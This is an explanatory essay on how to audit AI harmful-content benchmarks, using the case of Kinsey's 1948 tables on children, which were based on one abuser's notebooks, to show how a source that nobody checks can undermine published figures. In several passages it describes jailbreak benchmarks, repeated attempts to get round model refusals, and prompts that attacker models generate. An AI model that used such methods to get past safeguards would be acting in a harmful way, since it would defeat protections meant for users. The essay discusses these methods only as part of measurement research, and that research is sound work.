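# Kinsey's single-source data on children and how to audit AI benchmarks built from harmful material

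## What a harmful-content benchmark is and why its sources are hard to check

Alfred Kinsey, an American biologist, published *Sexual Behavior in the Human Male* in 1948. The book included tables on the sexual responses of children, and its text referred to nine sources. In December 1995 John Bancroft, then director of the institute Kinsey founded, said that the material in the tables came from one man. That man had sexually abused the children and kept notes; The Seattle Times, in *Critics* (1995), put the number of boys at 317. Readers could not have learned from the printed figures that they came from a single abuser. People who test AI systems for harmful content also publish figures based on disturbing material whose sources few readers can examine. How can an outsider trace that material and judge how far to trust the figures?

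### From item to failure rate

A harmful-content benchmark is a fixed set of test inputs, called items, that testers use to measure how often an AI system produces harmful content or fails to recognise it. The systems tested are mostly large language models, programs that have learned from very large amounts of text to answer written requests with text. Many items carry a label, which records a judgement of whether the item is harmful or what kind of harm it involves. AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry association MLCommons, covers twelve categories of harm, ranging from violent crime and child sexual exploitation to defamation and careless financial advice.

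Suppose someone builds a benchmark for petty deceit. One item, labelled "deception", asks the system for a note that will convince a flatmate that the last slice of cake has gone mouldy, so that the user can eat it. The testing software sends the item to the system, which may write a plausible note or refuse. It may also do something in between, such as saying that lying to flatmates is unkind but vaguely hinting that the user could mention how old the cake looks. The software then passes the item and the answer to the grader, the person or model that decides whether the answer counts as a failure. If the benchmark has 200 items and the grader finds 14 failures, the failure rate is 7%.

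Real benchmarks run the same way on a larger scale. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes software that sends 12,000 prompts to a system and has a group of language models jointly judge each answer, because people could not grade that many answers repeatably. MLCommons then converts the percentage of violating answers into one of five grades. "Excellent" requires a rate of 0.1% or less. "Good" requires a rate between 0.5 and 1.5 times that of a reference, which MLCommons takes from small models with fairly open weights.

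A plain share of failures is the usual result. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 166 of them rely mainly or entirely on pass/fail proportions. In such a rate the note about the cake weighs as much as an answer to the worst item in the set. (Whether the rate measures danger at all is a matter of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the thing it is said to measure.)

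The half-helpful answer about the cake shows how much a result depends on the grader. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), which tests systems against prompts worded to get round their refusals, has graders score separately how far an answer legitimises the harm and how far it enables it. A second document sets which scores count as a violation, so that MLCommons can change the threshold without rewriting the scoring guide. The scolding answer with the hint in it would presumably score low on the first scale and a little higher on the second, and whether it counted as a violation would depend on the threshold.

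The choice of grading procedure can change a benchmark's result substantially. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, collected thirteen open models' answers to the prompts of five benchmarks, then graded every answer with each benchmark's procedure. ForbiddenQuestions' own procedure classified about 97% of the answers to its prompts as unsafe, while JailbreakBench's procedure classified about 12% of the same answers as unsafe. Quoting a failure rate without saying who or what did the grading therefore leaves out a large part of the measurement.

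The cake item could also be used to test whether a model recognizes harmful content. Companies that run chatbots and online platforms use moderation models to decide whether a request or an answer is harmful. Testers compare the model's verdict with the item's label, so if the label is wrong, a correct verdict counts as an error.

*CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) scored several moderation models this way. One of them, WildGuard, matched the labels on 97% of 180 items from XSTest, which tests whether models overreact to harmless requests. It matched only 66% of the labels on 270 items from ToxicChat, a set of real conversations between users and chatbots. Real conversations may be harder to judge, or their labels may be worse, and accuracy alone doesn't show which.

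### Where the items come from

An item's provenance is the record of who produced it, when, how and from what. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviews the provenance of 144 open datasets on language-model safety published between June 2018 and December 2024. Four origins are common.

People wrote about half of the 144 datasets by hand, and these people were mostly the researchers who published the accompanying paper. The smallest dataset, ControversialInstructions, has 40 prompts, which its creators used to test whether models would produce hate speech. Its source is easy to trace, but the prompts reflect only what one group of colleagues thought of.

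Paid or volunteer testers are another source. For AILuminate, MLCommons invited six organisations to submit full proposals and hired three, which delivered 24,000 prompts in roughly equal parts. The suppliers had to declare for each prompt whether a language model had written or translated any of it. Volunteers usually join through public competitions such as HackAPrompt, where players try to make a model break its instructions.

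Some benchmark items come from real users, as in ToxicChat, but Röttger and colleagues found very few other sets like it. Items can also be drawn from forums, though they may keep little of the original wording. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) started with 2,700 Reddit posts about health and finance. One model picked out the posts that asked for advice, a second sorted them by theme, and a third wrote twelve questions based on the remaining posts.

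Finally, models write some benchmark items themselves. DangerousQA consists of about 200 questions generated by OpenAI's text-davinci-002, according to *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026). Of the 102 datasets in the SafetyPrompts review that came out from 2023 onwards, 21 were written entirely by models. The more recent *SSP-Bench* (2026) gives a model older test collections and reports of real AI incidents, and instructs it to write new prompts about the same or related harms without copying. An auditor of such a dataset has to trace the history of both the model and the material it worked from.

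A single dataset can mix these origins. In the review, 34 of the 59 datasets from 2024 took some or all of their items from older sets, up from 10 of 43 in 2023. *Chain of Risk* (2026) combines seven older sources, including real user requests, into two pools of 41,000 and 2,000 prompts. It records which source each prompt came from, which is good practice, but this only leads an auditor to the older collection, where they still have to find out who wrote the prompt.

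A dataset's size is a poor measure of how many of its items were thought up separately. *HarmBench* (2024) has 510 distinct behaviours, counted after removing rephrasings of the same request. *AlbanianLLMSafety* (2026) reports that BeaverTails contains over 333,000 question-answer pairs. HolisticBias has 459,800 test cases, made by combining 26 sentence patterns with around 600 descriptive terms.

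### Why outsiders can seldom check

A sceptical reader of ControversialInstructions can ask its authors how they came up with a prompt. A forum post or competition entry often has only an account name attached, and the person behind it may have stopped using it years ago. A supplier's staff are also out of reach, because the benchmark's readers have no dealings with them.

Some contributors also have a reason to lie. Generating prompts with a language model is far cheaper than having people write them, so a supplier can save money by using one without disclosing it. Nothing suggests that AILuminate's suppliers did this. But the quality checks that Ghosh and colleagues describe concern variety, realism and coverage of the hazards, and a prompt can pass them all even if the declaration attached to it is false. Real chatbot users may also lie about themselves. One of the two kinds of user that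 AILuminate imitates knows a little about AI safety and gives a misleading excuse, such as being a safety researcher. When real users do this, the excuse becomes part of the record, so a conversation is weak evidence of who held it and why.

Harmful material is also hard to check because some prompts and answers would help a reader do harm, and some content is illegal even to possess. *DANGERLENS* (2026), a study of how models represent dangerous requests internally, restricts access to its prompts and annotations and publishes only aggregate results. That choice is defensible, but it leaves outsiders with little beyond those results to examine.

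AILuminate is somewhat more open. Its 24,000 prompts are split into two halves, one for practice and one for official grading. MLCommons has published a tenth of the practice half (1,200 prompts) and provides the rest on request. It keeps the official half secret, mainly because of test leakage, which occurs when benchmark items are in the training data of the system being tested. Yu and colleagues warn that as models train on more of the internet, they may already have been trained on items that were supposed to be new to them. A model trained on the cake request may have learned to refuse it but still write the note about stale biscuits, so its score would make it look safer than it is. Secrecy protects the score against this, but it also prevents outsiders from reading the items used to calculate it.

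Publishing everything has not produced careful documentation either. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026) covers 31 safety benchmarks and their code. Only 6% of the code repositories include any ethical considerations, and some display harmful content without a warning. Only 39% run without modification, so a reader with all the files may still fail to repeat the test, or may repeat it in a slightly different form.

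The last obstacle is that few people want to read this material, and those who do can only take so much of it. MLCommons had fifteen volunteers check 30 to 50 AILuminate prompts each for realism. That comes to at most 750 readings across four languages, while there are 24,000 prompts in English alone. The annotators for *DANGERLENS* were warned beforehand and could take breaks or skip items. These are reasonable protections, but they probably also mean that the most repellent items, whose labels most need confirming, get the fewest readers.

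### Who relies on the scores

AI laboratories cite benchmark results in their system cards, the documents that describe a new model and how it was tested. Khan and Hadfield-Menell give OpenAI and Anthropic as examples, and add that independent auditors base deployment recommendations on such results. Readers cannot always tell from a card what the test was. In mid-2024, Röttger and colleagues reviewed 29 releases of leading models. Sixteen included at least some quantitative safety results, and 11 of those used the company's own undisclosed data, including three that relied on such data alone.

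*Auditing the Audit* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) compares three government documents on AI: Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act, which is binding law; the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is voluntary; and a Chinese national standard, GB/T 45654. All three call for documented evidence of what a provider measured, how, and with what uncertainty, but none prescribes a particular academic benchmark. A company subject to Article 55 in 2026 can therefore present a failure rate from a test it chose, and the official who receives it has to judge from the paperwork whether to trust the test items behind it.

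## How one man's records became Kinsey's data on children

Readers of *Sexual Behavior in the Human Male* were in much the same position as that official. The book was more than 700 pages long, and a university and a famous foundation backed it. For nearly forty years, hardly anyone asked where its figures on children came from.

### A project built on interviews

Kinsey taught zoology at Indiana University and studied insects before he studied sex. According to the Kinsey Institute's *75th Anniversary Historical Review*, he collected more than 7.5 million gall wasps to study how they differed from one another. In 1938 he took charge of a new course on marriage. Students kept asking him whether they were normal. He found little research to answer them with, so he began asking them about their own sex lives. Some parents and ministers objected. In 1940 the university's president told him to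 choose between the course and the research, and he gave up the course.

Kinsey wanted 100,000 sexual histories. His work on wasps had taught him to trust large numbers, and he expected that histories from enough people in enough places would give him a picture of the whole country. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for much of the work, as the Rockefeller Archive Center's *Funding a Sexual Revolution* recounts, which allowed him to hire other interviewers. One of them was Paul Gebhard, an anthropologist who later succeeded Kinsey as director. In PBS's *Paul Gebhard Interview*, he says that every interviewer had to memorize a little over 300 questions. They recorded the answers in code on a page or two, so that nobody outside the team could read them. The team eventually interviewed about 18,000 people.

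Adults in such interviews could describe what they remembered of childhood, but nobody remembers being a baby, so Kinsey needed another source for figures on very young children.

### What the tables reported

Tables 30 to 34 of the 1948 book give figures on the supposed sexual responses of more than 300 children, aged two months to fifteen years. Kinsey presented the figures as facts of physiology, but at least most of them are records of child sexual abuse.

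Kinsey told his readers that the information came from adults recalling their own childhoods, from parents and teachers who had observed children, and from interviews with nine men who had abused children and described how the children reacted. A careful reader in 1948 could therefore see that some of the evidence came from abusers, but not which figures came from whom. In the PBS documentary *Kinsey* (2005), Bancroft remarks that it is "not entirely clear from reading the book where this comes from".

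The book sold more than 200,000 copies within two months, but few people asked about the data on children. The public argued about adultery and homosexuality. Kinsey's scientific critics and the three statisticians who came to Bloomington to review his methods concentrated on the adults he had interviewed and how he had chosen them.

### Reisman's questions

In 1981, Judith Reisman, a conservative American author with a doctorate in communications, called Kinsey's data on children fraudulent in a paper she gave at the Fifth World Congress of Sexology in Jerusalem. She also asked for an investigation of his team and his institute. Reisman's *Kinsey Sex and Fraud*, which recounts this, says that academics never carried out an objective investigation and presents the book as her response.

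Gebhard did reply to her. Crosswalk, a Christian website that takes her side, quotes a letter in which he told her that the data came from parents, teachers and "male homosexuals", and that some of the men had obtained it by abusing children. The website quotes only fragments of the letter and fills the gaps in its own words, so it is a poor guide to exactly what Gebhard conceded. But the list of sources is close to the one in the 1948 book. It includes several kinds of informant, with no indication that one man mattered more than the rest.

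The dispute moved beyond conferences in December 1990, when Clarence Tripp, a psychologist who had known Kinsey, defended the data on Phil Donahue's television show. He said that the men were "trained observers" and had certainly not been in prison. Reisman sued the Kinsey Institute, its director and the university for defamation in 1991, alleging that they had tried to suppress her book, and a court dismissed the case in 1994. In 1992 the magazine *The Scientist* published a commentary on the affair by J. Gordon Muir. In a reader's letter replying to it, *Investigation Needed*, Hirsch wondered why the book's findings had attracted so little attention and called for a full correction of the scientific literature.

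Reisman herself is probably part of the answer to Hirsch. She also believed that pornography floods the brain with toxins and that a homosexual movement had given rise to the Nazi Party, and most academics wanted nothing to do with her. That was understandable, but her other opinions had no bearing on whether the figures in four or five tables had a proper source, and someone with access to the files could have checked in 1981.

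### Bancroft looks at the files

Bancroft became director in May 1995, according to Indiana Public Media's *Kinsey Institute Director Dr. John Bancroft*. By September a conservative group was attacking the children's data again, and Gebhard, long retired, defended it to the *Herald-Times*, a Bloomington newspaper. He said the research would have been impossible if the team had turned abusers in. He also said the team had known that the abusers it interviewed would go on abusing children and had done nothing about it.

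Bancroft gave his own answer that December and a fuller one to Gary Pool of *The Humanist* in 1996. The data in tables 31 to 34 came from the journal of one man, who had started it in 1917. The events it recorded took place before Kinsey published his reports. Bancroft's finding covers four of the five tables. For table 30, readers still have only Kinsey's description.

Indiana University Press reissued the book in 1998, and the tables are still in it.

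### The man and his notebooks

Kinsey heard about the man, then 63, in 1945 and went to meet him. The man, whom PBS calls Rex King, said he had abused several hundred children, most of them Mexican migrants who lived near him. He had kept a detailed record in several notebooks, which he gave to Kinsey.

The number of children comes from King himself, as does the rest of his life story. In the documentary, Jonathan Gathorne-Hardy, one of the two biographers, retells King's claim that he had slept with seventeen of his relatives and with countless other men and women. Some or all of this may be true, but King may also have been showing off to a professor who had travelled to hear him, and Kinsey had no obvious way to tell which.

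James Jones, the other biographer, also identifies King as the man Kinsey relied on for the chapter on childhood sexuality. In PBS's *James H. Jones Interview*, Jones doesn't discuss the tables, but he describes a Kinsey who "worships data" and believes that society will think more clearly about sex if he can compile enough of it. Such a man would have found the notebooks hard to refuse. Wardell Pomeroy, a co-author of the book, later said that Kinsey "would have made a deal with the devil" to get data. Some members of the team firmly opposed using King's records.

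Gebhard had no such doubts. He told the documentary's makers that the team kept valuable data even though their source was a criminal, and that it protected King as it protected everyone else. Whether researchers may use data gained through crime is a separate question from whether the data are any good. The promise of secrecy explains why King's name is missing from the book, but not why the book refers to nine men. Kinsey could have kept the name to himself and still written that four of the tables came from a single informant.

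We can only guess why Kinsey didn't disclose that the data came from one man. He may have feared that one man with so many victims would be easier to identify than a group. He may also have seen that a table based on one abuser's diary would look much weaker than one based on several people's reports, and preferred not to draw attention to this.

### How firm is the single-source finding?

Some of this story is on the public record. Kinsey published the tables and a description of his sources, Bancroft made his statement publicly, and Gebhard admitted in a newspaper that the team had left abusers free. But the claim that King supplied everything in tables 31 to 34 rests on the Institute's reading of its own files.

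There is good reason to believe the director, who had little to gain by announcing that his institute's most famous book misled its readers. The two biographers agree with him, but this adds less support than it seems to, because anyone who writes Kinsey's life depends largely on the same archive and the same few surviving colleagues. If the files are misleading, the biographies may be misleading in the same way.

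But the finding was also convenient for the Institute, which critics were accusing of having had children abused for research. A lone offender who began his diary in 1917, when Kinsey was still a graduate student at Harvard, is a much less damaging source than a group of men following Kinsey's instructions. The starting date doesn't settle whether any of the abuse was done for Kinsey's research, since a diary begun in 1917 could have gone on into the 1940s. Bancroft's account may still be true, but an outsider would want to compare the notebooks with the tables before accepting it.

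Gebhard's recollections are the main evidence that the data came from more than one man. He told PBS that the team got its data from paedophiles, most of them in jail, especially in California. But King was not in jail when Kinsey went to see him, and Tripp had said on television that none of the men were. Perhaps Gebhard was thinking of everything the team had learned from offenders over the years rather than these tables. There may also have been other informants, since the documentary's narrator says that Kinsey took "nearly all" of the material from one person's diaries. The safest reading is that King's notebooks supplied the great majority of the figures, and that nobody outside the Institute can say whether anyone else supplied the rest.

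Critics have also named other offenders. Reisman (2019), in *Kinsey Crimes and Consequences*, writes that Kinsey collaborated with a Nazi who abused children. Showing that this man's data are in the 1948 tables would require matching his records to the printed figures; even proof that he and Kinsey were in contact would not be enough.

The most serious charge is that Kinsey himself experimented on children. Reisman writes of human experiments in a soundproof laboratory. Gebhard said the team never experimented on children and never hired anyone else to do so. Kinsey did interview some children, always with their parents present. Gebhard's denial is weak evidence by itself because he was a member of the team, but Jones, whose biography of Kinsey is unflattering, also concluded that the charge was groundless unless new evidence turned up. Bob Knight of the campaign group Concerned Women for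 America, a hostile critic, told Washington Monthly that Kinsey was probably a paedophile but allowed that there was no solid proof he had molested children.

The team took a serial abuser's records, promised him silence, and left any children he could still reach unprotected. That was very serious wrongdoing, though different from what Reisman alleged.

### The funding dispute in Indiana

Bancroft wrote in 2004 that campaigners had made Kinsey a scapegoat for many of society's problems. In February 2023 the Indiana House of Representatives voted to bar the Institute from receiving state money. Supporters of the ban brought up the old allegations about children. An opponent called them "warmed over Internet memes that keep coming back", and the *Indianapolis Star* described them as "long-held but largely debunked". By the end of May the Institute had lost its state funding.

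The newspaper's phrase "largely debunked" fairly describes the charge that Kinsey experimented on children, but not the charge that he published an abuser's records and misdescribed where they came from, because the Institute itself has said that the records were one man's. People who heard only that phrase could easily have concluded that the whole story was invented, while those who heard only the speeches for the ban could have come away believing that Kinsey experimented on children in a laboratory.

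The Institute is still part of the university. Its *Annual Report 2024* lists about $5.7 million in gifts and pledges raised that year. Its *FAQ* states that the Institute follows Indiana law on funding, and refers readers to an independent audit. It also states that the university reviews all of the Institute's studies and that the Institute rejects all forms of sexual harm. The history page on the Institute's website mentions the 18,000 interviews, the bestseller lists and a court case over 31 photographs that customs officers seized in 1950, but not the children's tables.

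### Why the tables fail as science

If Bancroft is right that King recorded everything in tables 31 to 34, Kinsey's first fault was to present one source as several. People reasonably give more weight to a report when others who have never met the first observer describe the same thing. But if a thermometer reads two degrees too high, the average of 317 readings will also be two degrees too high. In the same way, any mistake that King made consistently affects all the figures, however many children he counted.

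Such a mistake is to be expected, because a man who abuses children has a strong motive to believe that they enjoy it, and an even stronger one to make others believe it. He may record a child's distress as a sexual response, either dishonestly or because he persuaded himself long ago. The training Tripp mentioned would not correct this bias, because it teaches observers what to record and how, but doesn't change what they want to see. King was also recording the effects of his own acts, so he was very poorly placed to observe them accurately.

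A second observer might have caught the errors. Researchers who judge behaviour by eye commonly have two people rate the same event separately, then compare the ratings. King's notebooks contain only his own judgements. The only other people who could have said what happened were the children, and the tables contain nothing from them. Gebhard said that the team took what offenders told it "with a grain of salt", but the printed counts don't reflect that doubt.

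The figures also don't come from any kind of sampling. The children were those King could get access to, mostly from migrant families in one area, and he chose which of them to write up. No calculation can turn figures from that group into estimates for children in general.

Finally, nobody can repeat the observations, because doing so would mean abusing more children. Scientists can check observations of a one-time event by comparing independent records, as when several observatories record the same supernova. King's figures have no second record to compare them with, so any errors in them will remain permanently.

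Only the first of these faults depends on what Bancroft found. Even if nine abusers had supplied the figures, each would have had the same motive as King and would presumably have been alone with the child. Their victims would not have been a sample of any population either, and repeating the observations would still have been a crime. A reader could have compared the nine accounts, but men with the same wish to justify themselves might well have agreed and been wrong. A careful reviewer in 1948 could therefore have rejected the tables based on Kinsey's own description, without knowing that King existed.

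### What the tables could still show

Whether the tables are nearly worthless or entirely worthless depends on what someone wants to use them for.

The tables are worthless as evidence about children. They cannot show how many children respond in some way, or at what age, because that would take a sample and a reliable observer, and the tables have neither. A weaker claim, that such responses occur in at least some young children, would need only one well-attested case. But the three hundred cases are all badly attested and all come from the same man, so even together they can't establish it. If doctors have already established it from ordinary medical observation, the tables add nothing.

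Notebooks with dates and places might have helped the police find victims, or might help a historian work out how one man could abuse children for decades without anyone stopping him. When Kinsey turned the notebooks into statistics, he reduced the children to counts and kept very little that would serve either purpose.

The tables are still useful to historians of science as evidence about Kinsey. They show that when he had no other figures, he published ones he could not check, even though he trained his staff for months to ask neutral questions and thought other people's work on sex was unscientific.

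### The interviews with adults

None of this by itself discredits the 18,000 interviews. The people interviewed were mostly adults talking about their own lives, and the interviewer could ask again when an answer made no sense. Kinsey's team repeated questions to check for consistency, according to Washington Monthly, and re-interviewed a few people years later to see whether they gave the same answers. The Kinsey Institute counts 7,985 interviews by Kinsey himself, which means his colleagues did about 10,000. He had trained them, so they may have shared some of his habits, but data gathered this way is still very different from data taken from one man's diary.

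The interviews have their own weaknesses, especially in how the team chose people to interview, and critics pointed these out decades before King was publicly known. Those criticisms depend on separate evidence. Removing tables 31 to 34 from the book would not change any figure that the team calculated from its interviews with adults.

The case does damage Kinsey's credibility. He let readers think that one man's figures came from several people, so he may have been careless or evasive elsewhere, and it would be unwise to accept his other claims about his sources on his word alone. Outsiders can at least check the interview data, because the Institute has kept the coded answer sheets and researchers who can show that they need them may go to Bloomington to recount the answers.

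## Stating what the data must prove

Before auditors look into where a benchmark's items came from, they should write down the claim that the score has to support, because the same 200 items can be enough to prove one claim and no help in proving another. Kinsey's tables, for example, are worthless as evidence about children, though they are useful for studying Kinsey himself. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) lays out three steps: make the intended conclusion specific, list the conditions under which it would follow from the score, and collect evidence on whether each condition holds. Researchers often have to start with a broad claim, such as "the model is honest", and narrow it over several rounds. Draft guidance from NIST, the US standards institute, also starts with defining the objective. It was announced in January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

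### Five claims

A model failed 14 of 200 items on the benchmark for petty deceit. The company that built the model could use this result to support five different claims.

The most modest claim is that the model can fail in this way. A single item proves this if the model should refuse the request and a person has read the answer and confirmed that it is harmful. It doesn't matter who wrote the item. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call such a finding an "existence proof" and exempt it from their criticism of failure rates. The auditor needs the exact wording, the model's version and settings, and the answer, so that someone else can run the item again.

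It is not always obvious whether a model should refuse a prompt. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 "harmful" prompts, which included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts on political activities, they judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's rules, seven were borderline, and two were clearly fine. The set's creators had reported success rates of over 80% for attacks in that category. An answer to a harmless prompt does not show that an attack succeeded, however well the prompt is documented.

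No benchmark can prove that a model cannot fail in this way. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

The company could also claim that the model fails on 7% of these items. This claim describes only the test results, so the auditor has to know which items were in the set, who or what graded the answers, and what the testers counted. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives an example from the model card for Claude 2, an older Anthropic model. Anthropic reported that four of 328 prompts had produced an answer worse than a standard refusal, but it had collected five answers to each prompt, or 1,640 answers. Outsiders can calculate a rate per prompt from this but not a rate per answer, which matters because users receive answers.

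Most readers will take the 7% more widely, as a measure of how the model would do on other requests of the same kind. NIST's *New Report*, also from 2026, treats accuracy on a benchmark's own questions and accuracy on the larger universe of similar questions as separate quantities that testers must calculate differently. The wider reading requires the items to be something like a random sample of their kind, so their provenance matters. If three colleagues wrote all 200 items in an afternoon, the 7% is weak evidence about lies that none of them would have thought of. Even with a good sample, a perfect score leaves some doubt. Kaur calculates that a model with no failures on 520 independent items could still fail on up to 0.57% of items like them, at 95% confidence.

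A claim about the failure rate in real use requires knowing which users it covers, over what period, and how often they make each kind of request. King's notebooks could not support estimates for children in general because they did not come from a known population. Kaur shows that without some assumption linking the test to real use, a clean result puts no upper limit on the failure rate in use, because all the failures could lie in a kind of request that is almost absent from the test but makes up nearly all of the traffic. Kaur also compared two well-known benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real chatbot queries, and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. The queries came from ordinary use, and the prompts may be closer to what attackers send, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare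 them with.

A benchmark built from genuine requests can still have this problem. OpenAI bases its Production Benchmarks on real conversations, but it chose cases that its existing models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". An auditor could confirm that every item in such a set is authentic and still not know how often the model fails in use.

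Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the failure rate in each category by that category's share of real requests. Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 2.2% of a benchmark's self-harm items and 4.9% of its hate items. Self-harm makes up about 0.05% of real queries and hate about 0.14%, which gives roughly 1 and 7 estimated failures per 100,000 queries. Hate failures are therefore about six times as common as self-harm failures in estimated use, though the failure rate on the benchmark is only about twice as high. The method assumes that real requests are about as hard to handle as the benchmark's items, which someone would have to show. An auditor should also check the arithmetic, because Yu and colleagues put failures on violence and extremism at 1.15% of all queries, although by their own figures such requests make up only 0.79%.

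If the company claims that its model is safer than a rival's, some defects matter less. A test with unrealistic items may misstate both models' safety equally and still rank them correctly, but the testers must have treated both models alike. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a study that compared two methods of getting round a model's refusals. The new method succeeded on 89% of prompts and the older one on 31%, but the new one had 392 tries at each prompt and the older one had only one. With 392 tries, even a prompt that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once. A comparison of two models would be just as unfair if one had to withstand 392 tries and the other only one.

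The auditor also has to find out whether anyone created the items with one of the models in mind. For one of its tests, OpenAI had attacker models generate prompts designed to get past its earlier models. It says the lower refusal rates of GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol are therefore expected. Part of GPT-6 Astra's lead thus probably comes from how OpenAI made the items. To check that Astra had not merely learned to resist familiar attackers, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had not used to generate training data.

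Small benchmarks are also poor at distinguishing between models that rarely fail. Kaur calculates that testers need about 3,700 items per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between failure rates of 1% and 0.5%. NIST adds that two models can differ significantly on a benchmark's own questions but not on the broader set of similar questions.

Finally, the company may claim that the model is safe enough to release. This depends partly on how much risk people will accept, which can't be determined from any set of items. Kaur imagines a regulator who is undecided at first and considers an unsafe release a hundred times worse than a needless delay. To accept that the failure rate is 0.5% rather than 1%, the regulator would need 915 independent items with no failures. If the rates were 0.005% and 0.01%, the regulator would need about 92,000.

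The argument for release usually has several steps, and *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) warns that the whole argument can fail even when each step is sound. Suppose one study shows that the model rarely helps with petty deceit, and another shows that a filter catches most bad answers. If the second study used a different kind of request, the company can't simply multiply the two rates, because the bad answers the model still gives may be the ones the filter misses.

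### Does it matter where an item came from?

Someone could object that Kinsey is the wrong comparison. His tables reported what King claimed to have seen, and since nobody can observe it again, the figures are only as trustworthy as King was. A benchmark item, however, is a stimulus, like a word in a spelling test. Any teacher can test a pupil on "rhythm" again, and it doesn't matter where the word came from. If a model gives a harmful answer whenever testers send it the item, the honesty of the item's author seems equally irrelevant.

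The objection is largely right about the claim that a model can fail, and about the failure rate on a fixed list. But an item's origin still matters in other ways. If the benchmark's creators present the items as things that people really ask, they are making a claim about the world, which can be false in the same way as Kinsey's description of his sources. Origin can also affect the label, because whoever judged the item may have relied on what they knew about the user. It affects test leakage, since an item copied from a public forum is more likely to be in a model's training data than one written last week and kept secret. And it may determine whether testers can lawfully keep the item. If they have to delete it, nobody can run it again to check the published figure.

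Suppose a benchmark contains the item "I don't work for the council, but write me a letter from them telling the man at number 12 that his wind chimes break the noise rules." It is labelled "impersonation" and recorded as a real user's request from 2024. An auditor then discovers that a supplier's employee had a language model make up the request and the dispute it describes.

The item keeps much of its value. The text alone shows that the request is improper, so a model that writes the letter has still failed, and the failure rate on the 200 items stays the same. But the auditor no longer has any reason to think that people ask chatbots for such letters. If the same supplier delivered forty other "real" requests, those are now doubtful too. If the model that wrote the item is among those under test, the item may be easier or harder for it than for the others, which could distort a comparison.

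Now suppose the item had contained only the second half: "Write a letter from the council telling the man at number 12 that his wind chimes break the noise rules." The annotator labelled it "impersonation" because, according to the records, the user later admitted that he didn't work for the council. If the user didn't exist, there was no admission. A council officer could send the same request, and a model that wrote the letter would have done nothing wrong. So with a false backstory, this item doesn't even prove that the model can fail. It was a poor item even if the backstory was true, because the model never saw the admission. An auditor can tell the two cases apart by hiding the records and judging whether the text alone justifies the label.

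### Construct validity

Even a perfectly documented set of items may test the wrong thing. Psychologists developed the idea of construct validity for qualities that nobody can measure directly, such as personality. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes a 1955 paper in which Cronbach and Meehl wrote that the question of construct validity arises whenever people interpret a test as a measure of such a quality. Nobody can measure safety directly either. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that testers could define an unsafe answer as one that contains the word "hibiscus" and measure the failure rate very precisely, but the result would have nothing to do with safety.

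To check the validity of the petty-deceit benchmark, an auditor can ask whether its items cover the important kinds of lie or mostly concern a minor subject such as cake, and whether the score predicts how the model behaves with real users. The score should also correlate with scores on other tests of deceit, but not too strongly with scores on tests of something else, such as general knowledge.

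*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how well the creators of language-model benchmarks deal with such questions. Keyword searches and a language model narrowed down 46,114 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and 29 experts then reviewed the 445 that introduced a suitable benchmark. For each benchmark, the experts recorded how its creators defined what they wanted to measure, chose the tasks, scored the answers and justified their conclusions.

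About 78% of the papers included a definition, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Bean and colleagues give "harmlessness" as an example of a disputed term. About 12% of the benchmarks took all their items from easily available datasets, and another 27% took some. Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53% offered any evidence that the benchmark was valid. Nearly every paper had at least one weakness. Bean and colleagues turned their findings into eight recommendations with checklists, starting with a precise definition and ending with an explicit case for the benchmark's validity.

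The review has its own weaknesses. Most papers had only one main reviewer, and when a second person reviewed 46 of them, the two agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Only about 8% of the benchmarks concerned alignment, the category that includes harmlessness, and the review could miss benchmarks that companies released without peer review. *The Benchmark Trap* concludes that many benchmarks are "largely useless", which seems too strong. A benchmark may still measure what its creators wanted even if they gave no evidence of validity, although the auditor has no reason yet to believe that it does.

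Editing the items is one way to find out. Rewording the request for the note about the cake should not change the result, but asking for an honest note instead should. This kind of audit can fail unnoticed. Li and colleagues found that one of their edits, which changed the labels on the answer options, had never reached the text that the scoring program used on two of their five benchmarks. A model tested this way would seem unaffected by the edit because it had received the same text twice.

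### When safety scores follow ability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested in *Safetywashing* whether safety benchmarks measure anything besides a model's capability. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score based on twelve tests of knowledge and reasoning, then correlated these scores with the models' results on safety benchmarks. About half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. The correlation was 0.82 for ETHICS, which tests whether models recognise everyday moral considerations, and 0.81 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether they repeat common misconceptions. These correlations are about as high as the one between the maths sections of the two main American college entrance exams. A company could therefore train a larger model and advertise its higher scores on these benchmarks as progress in safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

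The tests closest to harmful-content benchmarks, three sets of prompts designed to get round refusals, did not follow this pattern. More capable models tended to do somewhat worse on them, with correlations between −0.28 and −0.43. Ren and colleagues note that a low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark good.

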